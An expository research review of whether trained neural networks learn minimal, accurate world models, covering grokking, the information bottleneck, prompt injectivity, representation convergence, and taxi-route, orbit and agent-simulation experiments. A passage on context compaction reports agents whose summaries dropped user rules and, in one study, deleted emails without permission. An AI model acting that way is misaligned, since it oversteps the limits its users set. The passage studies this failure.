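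The researchers tested both kinds of switch by training networks to say whether the handwritten digit in a picture was above or below 5. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and watermarks were reliable in training but useful only to a network that had memorised them. With more data, networks switched from colour to shape in one set of experiments and from shape to watermarks in the other. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

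Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's description length from how quickly similar networks learned it when no other clue was available. Their result is therefore good evidence that ease of learning predicts which clue a network will use, but weaker evidence that networks favour short programs in general.

The switch to watermarks suggests that enough data won't necessarily lead a network to model the right system. The watermarks improve predictions in training, so an optimal regulator for those conditions would use them. In a new setting with different watermarks, a network trained on less data could do better.

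### From memorising to a general rule

In modular addition, the general rule is both shorter and better. The sum of a and b modulo 97 is the remainder after dividing a + b by 97. Each number ranges from 0 to 96, so there are 97² = 9,409 possible pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which a network trains on 1,882 of these pairs and is tested on the rest.

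A network can fit the training pairs by memorising them or by learning modular addition. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) calculates that memorising n arbitrary answers with V possible values takes n log₂ V bits. For 1,882 answers with 97 possible values, that is about 12,400 bits, while a program for modular addition takes one short line.

Networks often find the longer solution first. They fit the training pairs but fail on new ones, and they start to get the new ones right only much later. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a transformer that learned addition modulo 113 as moving from partial memorisation to a highly compressed model of addition. In *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), several measures of the network's complexity fell as it began to generalise, though the paper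 does not claim a proof about gradient descent.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports the shift in all 20 runs on modular multiplication but not on a parity task. According to the paper, the network must first be able to memorise the data with much larger weights than the general rule needs. A penalty on large weights then gradually pushes it towards the rule. Such experiments with transformers usually include a strong penalty of this kind, so the designers supply part of the preference for simplicity. The long delay also depends on having few training pairs, and networks trained on a larger share of the table generalise without it.

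These experiments support the claim that gradient training can replace a long description with a short one, but they provide much less evidence about minimal regulators. If S is the pair of numbers and R is the answer, a complete lookup table and a program that adds would define the same mapping from S to R, because each pair has exactly one right answer. Neither would have any noise, and the answers from both would carry the same 6.6 bits, so Conant and Ashby's theorem gives no basis for distinguishing between them.

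The task also has no irrelevant input to discard and no choice between equally good answers. A more relevant experiment would add a third, irrelevant number to the input and accept either of two answers for each pair. A network could then learn to add perfectly and still, like the copier, choose its answer based on the irrelevant number.

### Trading success for simplicity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested more directly whether varied tasks lead to general solutions. In one experiment, each task was an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls. A transformer received a sequence of draws from one urn and predicted the next ball. They varied the number of urns in training and compared the network with two ideal predictors. One has memorised the training urns and uses the draws to infer which urn they came from. The other starts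 with every possible mixture equally likely, before any draws.

In a version with two colours, the two training urns might be 80% red and 20% red. After ten red balls in a row, the memorising predictor gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red, which is correct for the 80% red urn. The general predictor gives it a 92% chance, which is a better estimate if the urn could have any mixture.

The transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when there were few urns, and like the general one when there were many, although memorising many urns would still have given a lower training loss. For numbers in between, they behaved like the general predictor at first and the memorising one later, the opposite of what happens in modular addition. Wurgaft and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between the memorising predictor's lower loss, which counts for more as training continues,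 and its greater complexity, which grows with the number of urns. With three adjustable numbers, their formula predicted the networks' outputs very accurately in this and two other kinds of task.

Conant and Ashby use simplicity only to choose among optimal regulators, whereas the transformers learned a simpler solution that did somewhat worse in training. When they did, they weren't optimal for their training tasks, so a theorem that assumes optimality on those tasks didn't apply. They were close to optimal for the wider set of all possible urns, as someone who wants a general model would hope.

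It isn't clear how long this lasts. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many urns, though their formula allows the drift to take infinitely long when the two predictors give nearly the same answers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates, for a related task, that a transformer would never switch to memorising if it trained on more than about 7,000 different random processes. The threshold probably also depends on the network's size. In the urn experiments, networks with wider layers memorised more, and the fitted penalty for complexity fell rapidly as width increased.

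## Whether trained networks discard information they do not need

A bias towards short descriptions doesn't guarantee the minimal memory that Wentworth's theorem and Nayebi's corollary require. But according to one well-known theory, gradient training makes networks discard unnecessary information even when the training objective doesn't explicitly reward this.

### The information bottleneck

The theory is mainly the work of Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It uses minimal sufficient statistics. A function of the observation X is sufficient if it keeps all the information X has about S, the thing to be predicted. A sufficient function is minimal if it keeps as few distinctions as possible. In Wentworth's setting, the posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic.

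Exact minimal sufficient statistics are rarely practical, so Tishby and colleagues allowed a trade-off. If T is the activity of one layer of a network, the best T minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;S),

where β sets how much information about S is worth relative to the cost of storing information about X. This trade-off is called the information bottleneck.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured both quantities while small networks trained. Each input was a string of 12 binary digits. All 4,096 possible strings were equally likely, so the input had 12 bits of entropy. The network had to give a yes-or-no answer, and its units used the tanh activation function, with outputs between −1 and 1. To calculate the information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal intervals and recorded only which interval each unit's output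 fell into.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases of training. Information about the answer rose quickly at first, and then, for most of the training, information about the input slowly fell. They attributed this compression to the noise from training on small batches. Once the error is small, the noise dominates, and the weights drift at random among settings that fit the data. They believed that this loss of input detail largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. If they were right, training would produce the minimality that Wentworth has to assume.

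Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code. When they changed the activation function to ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

A single unit is enough to explain the difference. Suppose the unit multiplies a bell-curve-distributed input by a weight and applies tanh. When the weight is tiny, all the activities fall into a few intervals near zero. As the weight grows, they spread over more intervals and the measured information rises. When the weight is very large, nearly every activity is close to −1 or 1, so they occupy only two intervals and the information falls to about 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so its activities keep spreading out as the weight grows.

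Saxe and colleagues also found the same compression in tanh networks trained on all the data at once, without batch noise. Some tanh networks overfitted despite compressing, and some networks generalised well without compression.

### Why the amount of information is hard to define

The dispute is partly about what to measure. If X is continuous and a network has no randomness, a unit's activity is a number with unlimited digits, and those digits can determine X exactly. The mutual information between X and the activity is then infinite. If X has 4,096 equally likely values and each produces a different activity, the mutual information is 12 bits, no matter how the network was trained. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports proofs that with activation functions such as tanh, the mutual information is always either infinite or a constant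 that doesn't depend on the weights.

To get a number that changes during training, researchers have to limit the precision of the activity, either by dividing it into intervals or by pretending that it contains noise. The network itself has no such limit. With 30 intervals, for example, activities of 0.50 and 0.51 count as the same, but the next layer could still use the difference by multiplying it by a large weight.

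The choice of noise is just as arbitrary. Suppose a unit multiplies a normally distributed input with a variance of 1 by a weight w, and we add imaginary noise with the same variance. The activity then carries ½ log₂(1 + w²) bits about the input, which is 0.5 bits if w is 1 and 3.3 bits if w is 10. In a network without activation functions, we can raise w from 1 to 10 and divide the next weight by 10 without changing any predictions, but the network will appear to store more information.

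This difficulty does not arise in Wentworth's theorem because the memory it describes has distinct states, such as "low", "middle" and "high". To apply the theorem to continuous activity, someone must first decide which differences in activity count as different memory states.

Comparing two parts of the same input depends less on this choice. Saxe and colleagues trained a network on inputs with 30 components that helped predict the answer and 70 that were pure noise. The network's total information about the input never fell, but its information about the 70 noise components rose at first and then declined while the network was learning to use the other 30.

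This is good evidence that training can remove irrelevant information, but here the irrelevant inputs made the predictions worse, so ignoring them lowered the loss. The needless dependence on colour in the matching example doesn't raise the loss, so lowering the loss doesn't require removing it.

### Measurements in larger networks

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea of a compression phase for language models. The researchers studied OLMo2, a model family with published copies saved during training. They compared the direction of each internal state with a set of random directions to estimate how much information the states held about nearby input and output tokens. In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, information about the input first rose, then slowly fell for most of training. The model with 1 billion weights did not show this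 compression.

Across 47 models from several developers, the ratio of output information to input information had a correlation of 0.52 with benchmark scores, so this kind of compression seems to be related to performance. But the estimates depend on a chosen precision, and Conklin and colleagues present them as a way to compare models, not as the true entropy. The estimates also cover at most four tokens of context, whereas a theorem about memory concerns everything the network has read.

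In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used a more direct test on image networks. They tried to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from its output, then repeated this after replacing that layer's trained weights with random ones. If training generally discarded information, reconstruction should be worse with the trained weights than with the random ones.

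In 10 of 13 networks, less of the input's variance could be recovered on average from trained layers than from layers with random weights, but the differences were mostly small. They ranged from 10 percentage points less to 4 points more, with no pattern common to all the networks. The most consistent predictor of recovery was the number of independent directions in which the input varied, relative to the layer's number of outputs. Much of the loss therefore comes from passing an input that varies in many directions through a layer with few outputs, which also happens with random weights.

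### Language models give every prompt its own state

Language models provably lose almost nothing in the strict sense. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts lead to different internal states at the last token. The model uses this state to predict the next token. A function that always maps different inputs to different outputs is called injective.

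The theorem applies to standard transformers with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, and training can take any finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between the final states of two different prompts as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues show that it isn't zero everywhere by constructing one setting of the weights for which the distance isn't zero. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of making the two states equal. A gradient step can stretch or bend a region of weights, but it can't flatten a region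 that has volume into a set that has none, so the result still holds after training.

The researchers also looked for collisions, meaning pairs of prompts whose states were less than 10⁻⁶ apart. They ran 100,000 prompts through six language models, compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions.

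They also recovered prompts from internal states. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the state there. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. The algorithm requires the states at every position in a layer. Recovering a prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave finding an efficient method to future work.

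Taken literally, the theorem means that these models can't have minimal memories. A minimal memory would represent two prompts identically if they call for the same predictions, such as two versions of a question that differ only by an irrelevant space. But the theorem also holds for networks with random weights, so it isn't evidence about what training does.

It also assumes numbers with unlimited precision. A state made of 4,096 16-bit numbers, for example, holds 65,536 bits. Specifying 10,000 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 170,000 bits, so some prompts of that length must share a final state on a real computer. The tests suggest such collisions are extremely rare among ordinary prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that the parts of a transformer are not injective for arbitrary numerical inputs. Recovery works because real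 prompts are made of tokens, which make up only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Suppose a network's memory is a single number, 0.7000001 after a red signal and 0.7000002 after a blue one. The memory contains a full bit of information about the colour, but later layers would have to magnify the difference enormously to use it. The mutual information between memory and colour is the same as it would be if the memory stored the colour as 0 or 1.

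An alternative is to measure usable information, which is what a specified kind of decoder can extract. Spiridonov and colleagues measured it with a linear decoder, which can only add up weighted activities. More complex decoders recovered more of the input from narrow layers, so the result depends on the decoder. Even information that is easy to extract may have no effect on what the network does.

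In the colour example, a network that takes action S in both colours doesn't use the colour, even if its internal states contain it, whereas a network that takes S on red and S + 4 on blue does use it. One could therefore call a network's memory minimal if any two histories for which the same predictions are correct have the same effect on its later behaviour. This requirement is weaker than Wentworth's, and injectivity doesn't rule it out. A network can still fail to meet it, because a language model's predicted probabilities can shift slightly when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning.

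### Architectures that limit memory

A recurrent network, with its fixed number of stored values, eventually has to discard information because it has nowhere to put it. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, give a general limit for any memory of B bits. If a question has N possible answers and the right one has H bits of uncertainty before the agent consults its memory, the chance of error is at least

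(H − B − 1) / log₂ N.

For example, if an agent must remember one of 1,024 equally likely codes, H and log₂ N are both 10. With 4 bits of memory, the bound implies an error rate of at least 50%. The lowest achievable error rate is actually about 98%, because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 codes, so the bound is valid but loose.

The timing of the question matters much more. If the agent reads 100 such codes and only then learns which one it needs, it must store 1,000 bits to be sure of answering correctly, whereas 10 bits are enough if it knows the question beforehand. Wentworth's rich set of tasks has the same effect as learning the question late.

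Agents with a learned world model often have a bottleneck too. Those in the Dreamer family, for instance, encode each observation into a compact latent state, predict how that state will change and use the predictions to train a policy. But a compact state can still include unnecessary information. If training also requires the agent to reconstruct camera images from the latent state, it rewards storing details that are irrelevant to the task, such as the pattern on the wallpaper.

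A standard transformer stores its activity for earlier tokens, so it can select the relevant information from it after the question arrives. Colaco and Lahjouji note that after a hundred thousand tokens, this stored activity can take up more memory than the model's weights.

In all these cases, the architecture sets only an upper limit on how much information the network can hold. If a recurrent network can hold 1,000 bits and its task needs 10, the other 990 can hold anything.

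### What agents keep when they summarise

Transformers do face a bottleneck when a task outgrows their context. Software that runs language models as agents usually handles this by compaction, where a model writes a summary to replace the earlier history. This is close to Wentworth's setup, with the history as X, the summary as M and the user's later instructions as Y.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied what such summaries leave out. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program and were forbidden to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Later summaries were based on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely came back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73,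 although agents were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist.

Performance held up much better. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores were similar whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues explain that the agents could reread their own files, whereas the rules existed only in the context. The files are in effect part of the agents' memory, so a summary doesn't need to repeat them.

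The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, which contained 269 user instructions. Summaries omitted 6% of the instructions about which features to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

If the test score is the only measure of success, a minimal memory should omit rules that don't affect the score. If success includes following the user's instructions, these summaries store too little. In either case, the summaries aren't good evidence of minimality, because the study didn't measure how much useless detail they kept.

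Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, show how such an omission can change behaviour. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. In 28 of these, the summary had omitted the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell to 13, so the lost instruction explains much of the problem, but not all.

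In their wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of the instructions the researchers had inserted, compared with 81% in the real sessions that Salle and colleagues studied. The inserted instructions were often unrelated to the surrounding conversation, which may have made them easier to lose.

Facts can disappear as well. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had a model compress 2,000 facts about drugs by a factor of 37. The model could then answer only 8 of 20 questions about them, and replied to the other 12 that it no longer had the information. *KVMem* (2026) points out that an agent can't recover such details from a summary alone.

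### Whether different networks reach the same states

Nayebi's corollary suggests testing minimality by checking whether networks trained for the same tasks have the same internal states up to relabelling. Summaries probably don't meet this standard, since *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that a model isn't guaranteed to keep the same things from one run to the next. The evidence about networks' internal activity is more favourable.

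In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which states that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if the models differ in architecture or kind of training data. The main evidence came from comparing nearest neighbours, which for a given picture are the ten pictures that a network represents most similarly to it. If two networks' lists share six pictures, their overlap is 0.6. The overlap tended to be higher between more capable models.

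Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that size alone can inflate similarity scores. Width can change the score that networks get by chance, and deeper networks offer more layers to compare. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers have 2,304, so the best match is more likely to score high by chance. They corrected for this by shuffling the inputs to measure the scores that arise without any real correspondence. After the correction, the trend towards global similarity, which takes in the whole arrangement of representations, largely disappeared, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

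Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the global trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers, and they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures compare different properties, so the contrast between them isn't only a matter of scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that performance is linked to similarity only under the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers don't agree on what the networks are supposed to converge to.

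The local agreement is good evidence that networks learn some of the same structure, but weak evidence of minimality, because relabelling doesn't have to preserve neighbours. For example, one agent could store "low", "middle" and "high" as 1, 2 and 3, and another could store them as 2, 3 and 1. Their memories would match perfectly after relabelling, although "low" and "high" are neighbours only in the second.

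For transformers, exact matching up to relabelling is also too easy a test to pass. If two models each give every prompt its own state, their states correspond one-to-one, because each state identifies a prompt. This is true even if both models have random weights. A match therefore doesn't show that two memories are minimal, because two memories that keep everything must match too.

Networks can also compute the same function with very different internal activity. Kumar and colleagues showed this in 2025 with small networks that each draw a single image. Some came from an open-ended process in which people chose which images to evolve further. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to draw the same images, and the outputs were essentially identical. The evolved networks tended to represent a feature such as the symmetry of a face once and reuse it, while the trained ones split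 one regularity among separate parts and mixed unrelated features together, a pattern the researchers called fractured entangled representation.

These networks were tiny and their task was unusual, so the result may not carry over to large models. This kind of redundancy also doesn't conflict with Wentworth's form of minimality, because a memory that holds two copies of the same bit still has only one bit of entropy, although a description of how the network computes both copies may be longer.

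## Whether trained networks perform well enough on enough tasks

The theorems about regret require a network to succeed nearly as often as possible on a wide enough range of tasks, but they don't require it to be minimal. Many networks have excellent test scores, but the tests usually resemble the training data, so a high score may be weak evidence that a network would succeed on the wider range.

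### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. The training examples were trips based on real taxi rides, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions to follow. The researchers had the true street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, but did not show it to the networks. They trained one network on shortest paths, a second on shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

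Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes for new trips were valid. For the network trained on shortest paths, 97% were the shortest possible. The turn each network gave the highest probability was legal almost 100% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then applied two stricter tests. The state of a trip is its current intersection and its destination. A network "allows" a continuation if it gives every turn in the continuation a probability above 1%. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. The score in the table, called recall, is the share of these continuations that the network allows after the first route and rejects after the second.

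The last four columns show how many trips succeeded when the researchers forced detours. At each turn, with the probability shown, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network had to continue from there. They made sure a valid route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
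|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Low distinction scores are a sign of aliasing, but they are less clear evidence of it for the first two networks. In shortest-path data, a legal turn that leads away from the destination never occurs, so a perfect predictor would give it a probability of zero. The test would count this as a failure to recognise a legal turn. The first network's low compression score is harder to explain this way, because the shortest route from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

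The network trained on random walks separates different states almost perfectly, but half the time it also treats two routes to the same state as if they led to different states. This is the opposite of aliasing, and a minimal memory would treat the two routes as equivalent.

The detour results are stronger evidence, since a network only has to finish the trip. The first network's training routes average about 40 entries, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn should affect nearly a third of trips. The failure rate rose from 1% to 31%, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail.

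Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm used the true intersections and added a false street only when no true one could account for a turn. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When the researchers instead used correct routes with random errors inserted at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just occasional errors in following a correct map.

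### How legal moves can hide a wrong map

The 2024 paper uses a variant of Connect 4 to explain the high scores on ordinary tests. In this variant, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is almost never full.

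Two different positions can also allow the same moves for many turns. If a column holds 300 discs on one board and 400 on another, the next 600 discs in that column are legal on both, and the 601st is legal only on the first. A test of single moves would almost never detect that a network had confused the two boards.

Similarly, two intersections on the same avenue may both allow a taxi to continue north, so a network that confuses them can still give a legal direction. On a familiar route, the turns that would expose the confusion may never come up. Average regret can therefore be low despite a lot of aliasing, which Nayebi's theorem allows when few of the tests depend on telling the aliased states apart.

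### What the theorems would predict

Since a valid route always existed, the failure rate in the detour test is the network's regret. The network trained on shortest paths has a regret of 1% on ordinary trips and 92% when a tenth of the turns are detours. The theorem by Richens and colleagues requires small regret on every goal up to a given depth. This network doesn't meet that condition, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has an accurate map.

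The theorem also implies that an agent whose choices don't yield an accurate map must have high regret on some goals. Vafa and colleagues didn't use the theorem's own recovery procedure, so their maps don't prove that the streets were unrecoverable. But a bad map combined with failure on detours is what one would expect from the theorem. The experiment is good evidence that success on familiar tasks doesn't imply a complete model, but it isn't evidence against the theorem.

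The network trained on random walks comes closer to a counterexample. It completed 97% of trips when half the turns were random detours, even though its map was wrong in places. But a network can have low average regret and still get a few transitions badly wrong, and each of these can add a false street. Its success also fell to 51% when three-quarters of the turns were detours and each detour was the legal turn the network rated least likely. A counterexample would need low regret on every goal in the family.

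Variety in training evidently mattered a great deal. The random-walk network had 31 times as many training routes as the first network, but the number of routes alone probably doesn't explain its advantage. The second network had 31 million routes, a third as many as the random-walk network, and both had 1.5 billion weights, yet the second network still failed on detours. The researchers found the same contrast in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed immediately when they forced unusual moves, while one trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly.

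More data of the same kind may never fill such gaps. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) constructs a family of environments in which any method that learns only from recorded behaviour must have some regret in the worst case, even with unlimited recordings. A single informative experiment can reduce this regret to zero. For example, suppose every recorded driver avoids a bridge that could be a short cut or a dead end. The recordings are the same in both cases, but one attempt to cross shows which it is. Random walks partly serve as such experiments because they include turns that no sensible driver would take.

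### Planets without Newton

A detour is an unusual situation within a familiar task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the task itself changes. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

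They then trained the network further, on a limited number of examples, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's answers were poor. The researchers searched for a formula to fit the answers in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended only on a mass, not on distance.

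A simple method that received the true masses and distances recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The comparison slightly favors this method, because the network couldn't infer from positions the mass of a small planet, which hardly affects its orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the training examples. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and again got a wrong law.

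Some of the failure came from how the network received its data. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that the original design divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, which made predictions more stable.

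Even then, what the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. With 100, a network's internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost exactly and the force less precisely. With only two, it encoded the force more precisely than the ellipse. The network given 100 positions also predicted orbits better. Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses is enough for this task, without Newton's explanation of them in terms of forces. Forces involve further distinctions, but Wentworth's theorem would require a regulator to make them only if some task depended on them.

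The 2025 study found a related pattern in networks that had learned to predict Othello moves. When the researchers then trained them to reconstruct the board, the networks often made mistakes, but the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one. The networks had kept the information that their original training rewarded most directly. They must also have kept some information about how boards with the same legal moves differ, because those boards can have different legal moves later, and the networks' preferred moves were legal more than 99% of the time.

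### Models of part of the world

A network that fails on some tasks may still have a good model of part of its environment. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a world model only has to capture what is useful for its purpose. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the theorem by Richens and colleagues for such partial models in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*.

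Their theorem covers only the actions that a state affords, meaning those that have approximately their intended result. A robot hand beside a block can pick it up, but the same action from across the room closes on thin air. The agent must choose deterministically, and its chance of success must be within ζ of the best possible on tasks of up to n steps. It can miss this target on any given task with probability δ. For any positive ε, the observer's estimate of a transition probability is then wrong by φ + ε or more with a probability of at most

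ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ),

where φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

With n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.055, and the probability that the error exceeds 0.105 is at most 3%. If δ rises to 0.2, the formula's upper bound on that probability is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the probability.

The theorem tolerates occasional failures, but it assumes that failure on one task is independent of failure on others. The taxi networks' failures were not independent, because detours caused nearly all trips to fail together. An agent that is wrong about one street will probably fail many of the tasks that would reveal the mistake. The theorem also requires the agent to handle unusual sequences of the available actions, so success on ordinary taxi trips would not be enough for it to apply, even to the streets those trips use.

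Khetarpal and colleagues also tested whether partial models are useful for planning. In a simulation, a robot arm had to move three blocks close together, and a language model predicted the result of each action. When the planner considered every action, it never completed the task within ten steps. When the language model first narrowed the choice to feasible actions, the planner finished in five steps on average. The comparison used only four runs per method. It suggests that a partial model can be more useful than an unreliable complete one. But the researchers built the model into the planner, so the experiment doesn't test whether successful agents acquire such models by themselves.

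### Language models as predictors of their environments

The taxi, orbit and Othello networks each performed one narrow task. A single language model can now run commands in a terminal, edit software, search the web and operate phones and desktop computers. These tasks are much closer to a rich set, because the best action in each depends on many details of the environment.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) collected more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven such kinds of environment and trained language models to predict what the environment would return after each action. This training made them better agents on seven benchmarks. The paper cites the theorem by Richens and colleagues as proof that general agents must have learned a world model. But training agents to predict their environments should add little if their world models are already complete. The improvement suggests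 that these agents' models were incomplete, although the training may also have improved other skills, such as reasoning over long inputs.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured such predictions directly. It gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the complete state of a simulated software system, a command and the code that carries it out. The models had to predict the system's reply and its new state. When the command changed nothing, they got the state right 99% to 100% of the time, but so would a program that always predicted no change. When the command changed something, they were right only 10% to 23% of the time, and when it made exactly five changes, no model was right more than 4% of the time.

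These figures understate what the models can do. A predicted state counted as wrong if any detail was wrong, and some details, such as the time on the system's clock, weren't in the information the models were given. The models also had to answer without extended reasoning. But as with the taxi networks, someone who saw only the predicted replies would miss many of the errors. For four of the models, the predicted reply was perfect in 50% to 64% of the cases where a command made at least three changes and the predicted state was wrong.

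*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well eight models could predict changes in small simulated worlds over longer periods. A score of 1 meant that a model listed every change correctly and nothing extra. The table gives the range of scores across the models.

| What the models had to predict | Scores |
|---|---|
| Successive periods, with detailed rules | 0.24 to 0.72 |
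| Successive periods, with only general descriptions | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Results of their own actions, with general descriptions and feedback after each action | 0.16 to 0.53 |
| The world 48 time units ahead | 0.09 to 0.23 |
| What would have happened after a different action | 0.23 to 0.59 |

The very low scores in the second row are partly unavoidable, because a general description may not determine the exact amounts by which things change. The models scored considerably higher, 0.28 to 0.50, at predicting which rules would take effect. Several of the eight models were small, fast versions that developers offer alongside stronger ones, so the best systems may do better.

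Predicting the effects of one's own actions and predicting the effects of alternative actions also seem to be partly separate skills. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.49 on its own actions and 0.32 on alternatives, while Qwen-3.8 Flash scored nearly the same on both. The difference matters because a model of the environment, as Baltieri and colleagues define it, must cover actions the agent wouldn't normally take.

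Feedback helps explain how an agent can perform well despite predicting badly. A language model that edits software can run the program, read the error message and try again, so it doesn't need to foresee the result of 48 steps. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey of text world models, reports that errors accumulate when a model builds on its own predictions. It also finds a large gap between models that receive only instructions and models trained further as simulators.

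### Why these scores don't measure regret

The simulation tests measure how accurately a model states what will happen, whereas the regret theorems recover probabilities from an agent's choices. A model might choose well using information it can't state accurately, so low scores on these tests don't show that the theorems' conclusion is false for it.

Ordinary agent benchmarks measure success, but they usually don't establish how well the best possible agent would do. If an agent solves 81% of the tasks, its average regret is 10% if the best possible agent could solve 90%, and 19% if the best possible agent could solve them all. Benchmark designers also generally choose tasks for their practical value, not because different transition probabilities would require different actions.

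The detour test is closer to what the theorems require because it has a defined set of trips, a known best result and situations that were unlikely in the training data. Researchers could run a similar test on language models in simulated software. They could interrupt an agent's plan with random valid commands, confirm that the goal was still achievable, and measure how much less often the agent succeeded than the best possible agent. To apply the theorem by Richens and colleagues, they would also have to vary the goals enough to test each transition.

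## Whether the model is inside the network or only in its behaviour

The regret theorems, like Conant and Ashby's theorem, concern only what an agent does, so a network could meet all their conditions without using a model to choose its actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

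### A table with the same policy

The robot at the stiff door has to bet on whether it will get through more than k times in ten attempts. A designer could give it a table that lists "more than k" when k is 0, 1 or 2 and "at most k" for higher values. This robot would pass the same test as one that stores the probability 0.3 and calculates its bets, and an observer could recover 0.3 from either. The table does contain information about the door, since filling it in correctly requires some. But a robot that has only the table can't decide on a bet the table doesn't cover, such as one on two successes in a row.

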